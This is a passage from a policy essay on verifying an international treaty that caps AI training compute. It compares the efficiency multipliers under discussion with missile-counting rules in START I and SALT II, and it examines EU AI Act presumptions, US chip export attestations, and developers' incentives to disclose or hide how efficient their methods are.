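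Rodionov's agent also used more tokens, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the better instruction from the effect of the extra computation. The model stayed the same.

Some of these abilities may not be in the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) compared models that had a scaffold, a program that organises a model's work, with models trained to match them without one. The trained models fell short when they were the same size, but larger models, longer chains of reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The researchers' explanation is that, under an assumption from complexity theory, a model that answers in a few steps cannot carry out certain searches that a program calling it repeatedly can.

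An inspector could determine how many warheads a missile carried on the day of inspection by opening it and counting its reentry vehicles. To bound a finished AI model's capability, an inspector with full access to it would still need to know which programs its owner could combine it with and how much computation the owner could use for each answer.

### What an AI "type" could be

A treaty could still tie a multiplier to something fixed if AI had an equivalent of a missile type. START I defined types by measurements such as length, diameter and throw-weight, which both sides could check and which changed only when the owner built a different missile. For AI, the obvious candidates are architecture, training recipe and developer.

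An inspector with access to a model could check its architecture, the basic design of its network, but much of a model's efficiency comes from elsewhere. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines a training algorithm to include the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers), the schedule for how fast to adjust them, and the balance between the amount of data and the size of the model. Two developers could use the same architecture but differ in all of these and in the quality of their data.

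Defining a type by its whole training recipe would cover these differences. Inspectors could check a declared recipe by rerunning parts of the training on physically secured chips and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues list this among their options, but they also list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect check would establish only which recipe the developer had used, not how efficient it was. Because a recipe's multiplier can change with the size of the run, each type would need a curve instead of a single number. The parties would also have to decide how much a recipe could change before it became a new type. Under START I, a missile counted as a new type if its diameter changed by five percent. Nobody knows how to measure the difference between two recipes in a way that predicts how much their efficiency differs, and changing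 a few lines of code could affect efficiency more than a complete rewrite.

The developer is the easiest candidate to identify. Each company could have one multiplier for everything it trained, so less efficient companies would not be counted as if they matched the most efficient one. But a company can become much more efficient without changing its chips or buildings, by hiring a rival's engineers, stealing its methods or reading a newly published paper.

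No one appears to have published a definition of an AI type that inspectors could check and that would also keep the multiplier fixed. In the missile treaties, the same physical object met both requirements.

### Candidates for a physical ceiling

Even when a missile's test record was misleading, its throw-weight and the weight of a reentry vehicle limited how wrong the warhead count could be. The SS-18 counted as ten warheads, and the Soviet Union had reportedly practised releasing fourteen, but the missile could not have carried a hundred.

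The most familiar candidate for a similar limit on AI is the computation a person does while growing up and learning. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith used what scientists know about neurons to estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a human's learning over that time would take 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

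This range is too wide to base a limit on. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the low end in about a week and the high end in about 200 years.

A better estimate of the brain's computation would not solve the problem. People show that human abilities are possible with that much computation, but not that a machine would need as much. Similarly, a flight test in which a missile releases ten warheads shows that it can carry at least ten, whereas a throw-weight calculation limits how many it could carry.

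A child also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so a developer starting from scratch might need far more computation than a child. That would make the estimate a poor guide to the compute developers need now, but would not make it a minimum.

Information theory sets a floor on pretraining loss, because a model that predicts text can also compress it, and no method can on average compress text below its entropy, the amount of unpredictable information it contains. But nobody knows where the floor is, and Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki lists this among the difficulties of a limit based on perplexity.

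The floor limits how well a model can predict text, not how few operations it needs to learn to do so, so finding it would not give the parties a ceiling on efficiency. It is also unclear which capabilities come with a given loss. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

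Physics also limits how many operations a chip can perform with a given amount of energy. This bounds training compute, which inspectors can already estimate, but not the efficiency multiplier.

Without a known ceiling, negotiators cannot limit how far an agreed multiplier could be wrong, so the failure of the other conditions is more serious than it would have been for missiles. Improvement in training methods presumably has to end somewhere, but negotiators cannot use that limit without knowing where it is.

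### Warheads add up and capabilities do not

START I could set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads because a warhead counted the same on any missile. Capability scores can't be added in this way. Two copies of GPT-4o, which scores 127, are not equivalent to a model that scores 254. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 also doesn't measure the share of extra tasks that o3 can do, since the scale depends on which tests its designers chose.

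Effective compute has a unit, but a treaty has to limit it run by run, so errors are harder to tolerate. START I undercounted the planned American bomber force by more than 2,600 warheads and still limited both arsenals. An AI treaty could fail by assigning too low a multiplier to a single run, even if it counted every other run correctly.

Copying further weakens the comparison with missiles. A government had to build each additional missile, but a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so a cap on the number of models would do little to limit AI capability.

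The compute for running those copies does add up, because each running copy occupies chips. A ceiling on the total compute for running models would be closer to START I's ceiling on warheads than a ceiling on training is. It would limit how much work a country's models could do and how much they could gain from longer reasoning. But it would also restrict ordinary commercial use of AI, which a training limit can leave mostly alone.

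### What carries over from arms control

Inspectors can still count chips. Baker's 2023 comparison of AI with nuclear technology focused on them because algorithms and data, the other sources of AI progress, are harder to track. Baker found that the two technologies raise several of the same problems for verification. Both have civilian and military uses, both involve companies as well as governments, and both require inspectors to work close to secrets. Counting uranium or advanced chips helps with verification, and the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than uranium's.

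The main difference was that AI inspectors might have to detect violations with limited access to code, hardware or models, and Baker found no obvious nuclear precedent for doing so. The comparison therefore supports counting the compute in a training run much better than it supports judging how efficient the training methods are.

Baker concluded that with enough preparation, checks built into AI chips would mostly face problems that arms control had already managed. The strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. But Baker noted that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than the ratified treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught a large violation. Earlier safeguards on nuclear materials concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran,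 Iraq, Libya and Syria. A treaty that counts only declared chips could miss a secret cluster in the same way.

Baker and colleagues later broadened the proposal to include monitoring devices outside the chips and checks that rely on people. They also pointed out that even if inspectors could verify that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, someone would still have to work out whether that limit kept the world safe. Daley identifies a further limit to the analogy. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, but a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

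Dean and Larsen argue that companies could log all their computing work and that robust audits could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. That error hardly matters compared with the error in the multiplier, which might be wrong by a factor of several.

Accurate counting is less useful when the cap is low. Baker and colleagues designed their system for uses of thousands of chips over several months. With a multiplier of 30, high enough to cover the enhancements described above, about 390 H100s could reach the raw cap in 100 days. The system was not meant to monitor clusters that small. A high raw threshold, however, can miss relevant cases. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

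The presumption against a party that hides something also carries over to AI. SALT II made the owner of an aircraft show that it was not a bomber. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They add that a treaty can also make the refusal itself a violation. An AI treaty could assign the highest multiplier to any run whose developer would not let inspectors examine it. Inspectors could apply this rule without knowing what the developer was hiding. But the parties would have to agree on the highest multiplier, since no physical limit sets one.

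Governments can still use an agreed figure to get past a dispute that evidence cannot settle. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political rather than scientific judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. An efficiency multiplier would also be a political judgement, and agreeing on one could be just as hard.

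## Letting a developer show that it is below the worst case

A worst-case figure is easier to accept if a party can qualify for a lower one. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption, in which an authority assumes something about every member of a class unless a member proves otherwise in its own case. SALT II applied such a rule to aircraft built to a bomber's design, counting them unless they had observable differences.

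Under an AI treaty, every developer would start at the agreed multiplier, M. A developer that proved a lower multiplier, p, could use L ÷ p of raw compute instead of L ÷ M. With the earlier limit, L, of 10²⁶ FLOP and an agreed multiplier of 6, a developer that proved a multiplier of 2 could train with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁵, because the treaty would no longer count effective compute that the developer did not have.

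No government appears to have applied a rebuttable worst-case presumption to training efficiency, but the European Union and the United States have rebuttable presumptions for AI models and chips.

### The European presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. This category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

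A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text as of July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the presumption stands.

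The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The main evidence is the model's actual or expected capability, shown by benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, including the architecture, data handling and training techniques. A provider cannot argue that its safety measures have made an advanced model harmless.

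Filing the arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the provider has to notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

A general-purpose model that was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and still falls well short of the frontier has usually used a lot of compute for what it can do. The procedure is therefore close to a way for a provider to prove that its model is inefficient, mainly by showing the model's results.

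The weakness is that the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP while the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, because the Commission does not tie the term to a set level of capability. More and more models therefore cross the threshold without coming near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission has the power to change it, and better algorithms are among the permitted reasons.

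Until it does, each provider has to argue its own case. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until 2 August 2026, and companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So there is probably little experience yet of how it treats a rebuttal.

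For a rule meant to limit capability, the more serious gap is below the threshold. The presumption does not cover an efficiently trained model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however capable it is. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk, but it then has to justify the designation.

### When the original compute is unknown

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Often only the original developer knows how much compute the original model used.

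A modifier that does not know the total and cannot estimate it has to assume a low one. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission substitutes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the modifier becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it substitutes 10²³ FLOP, the level above which it generally treats models as general-purpose, and the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Each substitute is normally the lowest total that a model of its class could have, so the assumption makes as many modifiers as possible count as providers. Suppose the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A company that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model before it took on a provider's duties, while a company that did not know would take them on at 3.3 × 10²⁴.

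A modifier can rebut the assumption by learning the original model's actual training compute or by estimating it. The European Commission describes two ways to estimate it, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The assumption burdens the modifier, but the original developer has the actual figure and loses nothing by withholding it. A treaty would do better to put the burden on the party that has the evidence.

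The rule also does not cover enhancements that use less than one percent of the original compute, though these can greatly improve a model.

### Chips presumed restricted until someone attests to the transistors

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule covering chip factories and the companies that package and test chips for them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). When one of these companies wants to export an advanced logic chip, officials presume that the chip is a restricted one for data centres, and the company needs a licence unless it overcomes that presumption (JD Supra, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*).

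It can do so with an attestation from a reliable source. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the source can be an authorised chip designer, the factory or an approved packaging company. The attestation mainly concerns the number of transistors in the finished chip. The threshold is between about 30 and 40 billion, depending on the year of export and on whether the chip contains high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

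The law firm WSGR notes that a factory can rely on its own attestation only if the packaging takes place outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China. The condition makes sense because factories produce dies, separate pieces of silicon that a packager can combine into one larger chip, and a factory that ships bare dies cannot know how many the buyer will combine. A die under the limit is like a missile platform with room for more warheads, since its current count does not cap the count of the finished chip.

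A transistor count is a good thing to ask for because the factory made the transistors, an outsider can check the number on a finished chip, and it reveals little about how the chip works.

Enforcement has been the weak point. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce a separate rule on AI exports. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained that this left it unclear whether factories such as Taiwan's TSMC still had to make the checks before shipping unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. He said such shipments had helped to supply the Chinese company Huawei. An April amendment from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, so the bureau evidently still treats the rule as in force.

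A government can also soften a presumption without changing the technical threshold. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, and began to decide case by case. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that there are enough of the chips for American buyers. The default changed because of policy, and an efficiency multiplier would be open to the same kind of pressure.

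### Testing the finished model

A state that wanted a lower multiplier for a training run could let a joint team test the resulting model, which is the closest counterpart to opening a missile for inspection. The team would work out how much compute the reference method would need to match the model's scores, and the run would count as that amount instead of M × C.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three difficulties with evaluating a rival's model. The evaluators need to know they have the right model, both sides need to keep their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure.

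For the first two, the report suggests trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. The team would check that the code and weights in the sealed area match those the developer trained or deployed. The report predicted that basic versions would be available soon but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

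A START I inspector who counted eight reentry vehicles knew that there was no ninth, whereas a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound is enough to catch a violation, but a developer seeking a lower multiplier has to show that its model cannot do more, and it gains from every question the model gets wrong. The evaluators would therefore have to try to raise the score themselves, for example by training the model further. They would also have to apply the same margin for later enhancements to a measured figure as to the worst-case one.

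Timing is another problem, because the model does not exist until the developer has spent the compute. The EU accepts forecasts for this reason. A treaty could instead release the compute in stages and test the model at each stop. It would charge the developer at the measured multiplier for the compute already used, and at the worst-case multiplier for what came next:

next stage = (L − p × C) ÷ M

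Here C is the compute used so far and p is the measured multiplier. With L at 10²⁶, M at 6 and p at 2, the first stage would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluators would find this equivalent to 3.3 × 10²⁵, which leaves 6.7 × 10²⁵ and allows a second stage of 1.1 × 10²⁵. Each stage would close a third of the remaining gap, so after six stages the developer would have reached 91 percent of the limit, compared with 33 percent without the tests.

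The scheme works only if no stage adds more capability than M allows, but a developer could leave reinforcement learning, which may add more capability per operation, until last.

Somebody would also have to run the tests. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied how 33 arms control treaties are verified. They point out that a chemical weapons inspector looks for a substance, while an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs continually, because capabilities change every six to 24 months.

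### Inspecting the training code

Inspectors could look at a run's method instead of its result. They would read the code and data, confirm that the developer had used them, and assign a multiplier to the methods they found.

Not all of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include the necessary checks. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof that a model came from the declared training, and three include rerunning declared work. Rerunning needs a shared computing facility, which the *Mechanisms* report calls "a tall order" because every party has to trust it with secrets.

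The most promising alternative in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared work. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods need years of research. Until those methods are ready, the report suggests, physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, but a party with secrets wants to avoid giving more access.

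One advantage of inspecting code over measuring a company's overall efficiency is that inspectors need to know only which methods went into the run in question, because the treaty limits individual runs. A company can therefore keep better methods in reserve without invalidating its proof.

The parties could make rebuttal easier by publishing a list of standard training recipes, with a measured multiplier for each. Any developer that followed a recipe could then claim its multiplier. The developer would not have to disclose its methods, since they would already be public. The approved techniques in the MIRI draft agreement could be a starting point for the list.

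The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a provider complies if it follows a published harmonised standard. But the European Parliament's online briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet requested any such standard for general-purpose models.

A standard recipe would suit developers whose methods are ordinary. It would not show how much their data contributes, and the data is often their most valuable secret. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the training run used nothing better than the recipe, and that the developer did not improve the model with secret methods afterwards.

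### Limiting research instead

A nuclear test ban makes it harder for both sides to trust a new warhead design, without requiring either to know what the other has designed. A limit on algorithm research would work the same way. No state would have to prove that its methods were poor, because methods would improve too slowly to make the agreed multiplier obsolete.

The MIRI draft restricts such research, but the idea has little support elsewhere. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only two of the eight proposals would monitor where AI researchers work, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both. The comparison covers agreements that depend on controlling hardware, so it may understate interest in limits on research.

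Small experiments would be the hardest to police. Daley describes a similar dispute about underground nuclear tests, which a government could muffle by setting off the explosion in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed the assumptions most favorable to evasion, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and how much a government would lose if caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science alone did not settle how much risk was tolerable. A small AI experiment would not need hiding in this way, because it looks like any other work on a cluster.

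A limit on large experiments would be easier to check and might still be worth having. Because the gain from a method can change with the size of the run, a company that could test only at small scale would be less sure of its methods, like a military with too few test flights. It could still risk using them, since a failed training run wastes only money and time.

Daley also notes that a group of scientific experts worked on test-ban verification methods for two decades, within existing arms control institutions. He thinks AI needs short cycles of joint testing, perhaps starting unofficially, before governments harden their positions.

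### What the proof gives away

Daley builds on an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis. The problem is most severe when permitted and prohibited work share a building, as they do in AI data centres.

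Even a narrow report can leak information. Daley points out that a series of plain compliance statements may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI will later extract more from stored data. He wants the inspected party to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but this work falls well short of protection against a hostile state.

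He is writing about compute. Efficiency is harder, because a developer can disclose the number of operations in a training run without revealing its methods, whereas the efficiency multiplier measures how good those methods are. At sixfold growth a year, a government that proves a multiplier of 2 when the best is 6 reveals to its rival that it is about seven months behind.

Declining to take part also reveals information, so a leader cannot keep its position entirely secret that way. If the parties know that five developers could each gain compute by proving a lower figure, and only four do, the fifth probably has methods close to the worst case. Economists call this effect unravelling.

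A leader that opened its code would show its rivals how to catch up. A lagging developer would risk less by opening its code, at least with respect to the leader, which has little to learn from inferior methods. Other lagging developers might learn more.

Who reads the proof therefore matters a great deal. A provider that describes its training techniques to the European Commission is informing a regulator that has to respect business secrets and does not compete with it. Two rival states usually inspect each other instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while treaties among many states used an international body's inspectors about 47 percent of the time. If Washington and Beijing followed the bilateral pattern, each would submit its evidence of inefficiency to the other.

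### Who would accept the rule

A multiplier set at the leader's real efficiency overcounts the effective compute of every other developer. To set it there, the parties must also know that efficiency, and the leader benefits from hiding it. Suppose the leader's multiplier is 6 but the parties believe the highest multiplier is 3. They would cap raw compute at 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader could reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, twice the limit.

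Rebuttal lets the parties reduce this problem by setting the starting figure well above anything they think exists. The table compares a starting multiplier of 6, equal to the leader's, with one of 12.

| Developer's real multiplier | Raw cap after proving it (FLOP) | Gain if the starting figure is 6 | Gain if the starting figure is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the leader) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | none | 2 times |
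| 5 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 times | 6 times |

If the starting figure is 6, the leader has no reason to prove anything, and a developer at 5 is unlikely to open its code for a fifth more compute. A starting figure of 12 would halve the compute the leader could use unless it proved its own figure, which gives it a reason to disclose the information the parties most need. But the higher figure also overcounts every developer until the proofs work, and no one yet has a reliable way to prove an upper bound on efficiency.

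Developers would have a new reason to deceive. A company whose best methods had a multiplier of 6 could present an old recipe, receive a figure of 2, and then train with its best methods up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be 3 × 10²⁶ of effective compute, three times the limit. Inspectors would have to check the methods of every run that claimed the lower figure. An honest developer that was behind could reach the same position by catching up, so the treaty would need something like the EU's duty to notify again when the facts change. That developer would also still have the extra chips it had bought for its larger runs, and could use them for a breakout.

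A laggard still has good reason to want rebuttal, because it could then reach the same limit as the leader. However, a developer with a multiplier of 2 would have to buy three times as many chips to reach it. Monitoring would also give the laggard earlier warning of the leader's progress, and Daley thinks the laggard may welcome that.

The leader has the opposite interest, because a plain worst-case rule preserves its advantage and rebuttal would let its rivals train up to the same limit. The leader might therefore accept the multiplier but oppose the exceptions that make it tolerable to everyone else.

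According to Daley, even an agreement on monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a small lead will last. The side that is ahead might also agree because it fears what its own systems could do, or because it would rather face a capped rival than an uncapped one. McCandlish's view that a lower threshold could reasonably burden Anthropic more is one small sign that a leading side might agree.

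Governments can also offset an unequal rule with a concession on another issue, as Gromyko expected Washington to do in exchange for Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. A lagging AI developer that could not prove its inefficiency without exposing its code might accept the full multiplier in exchange for a larger compute allowance for running its models.
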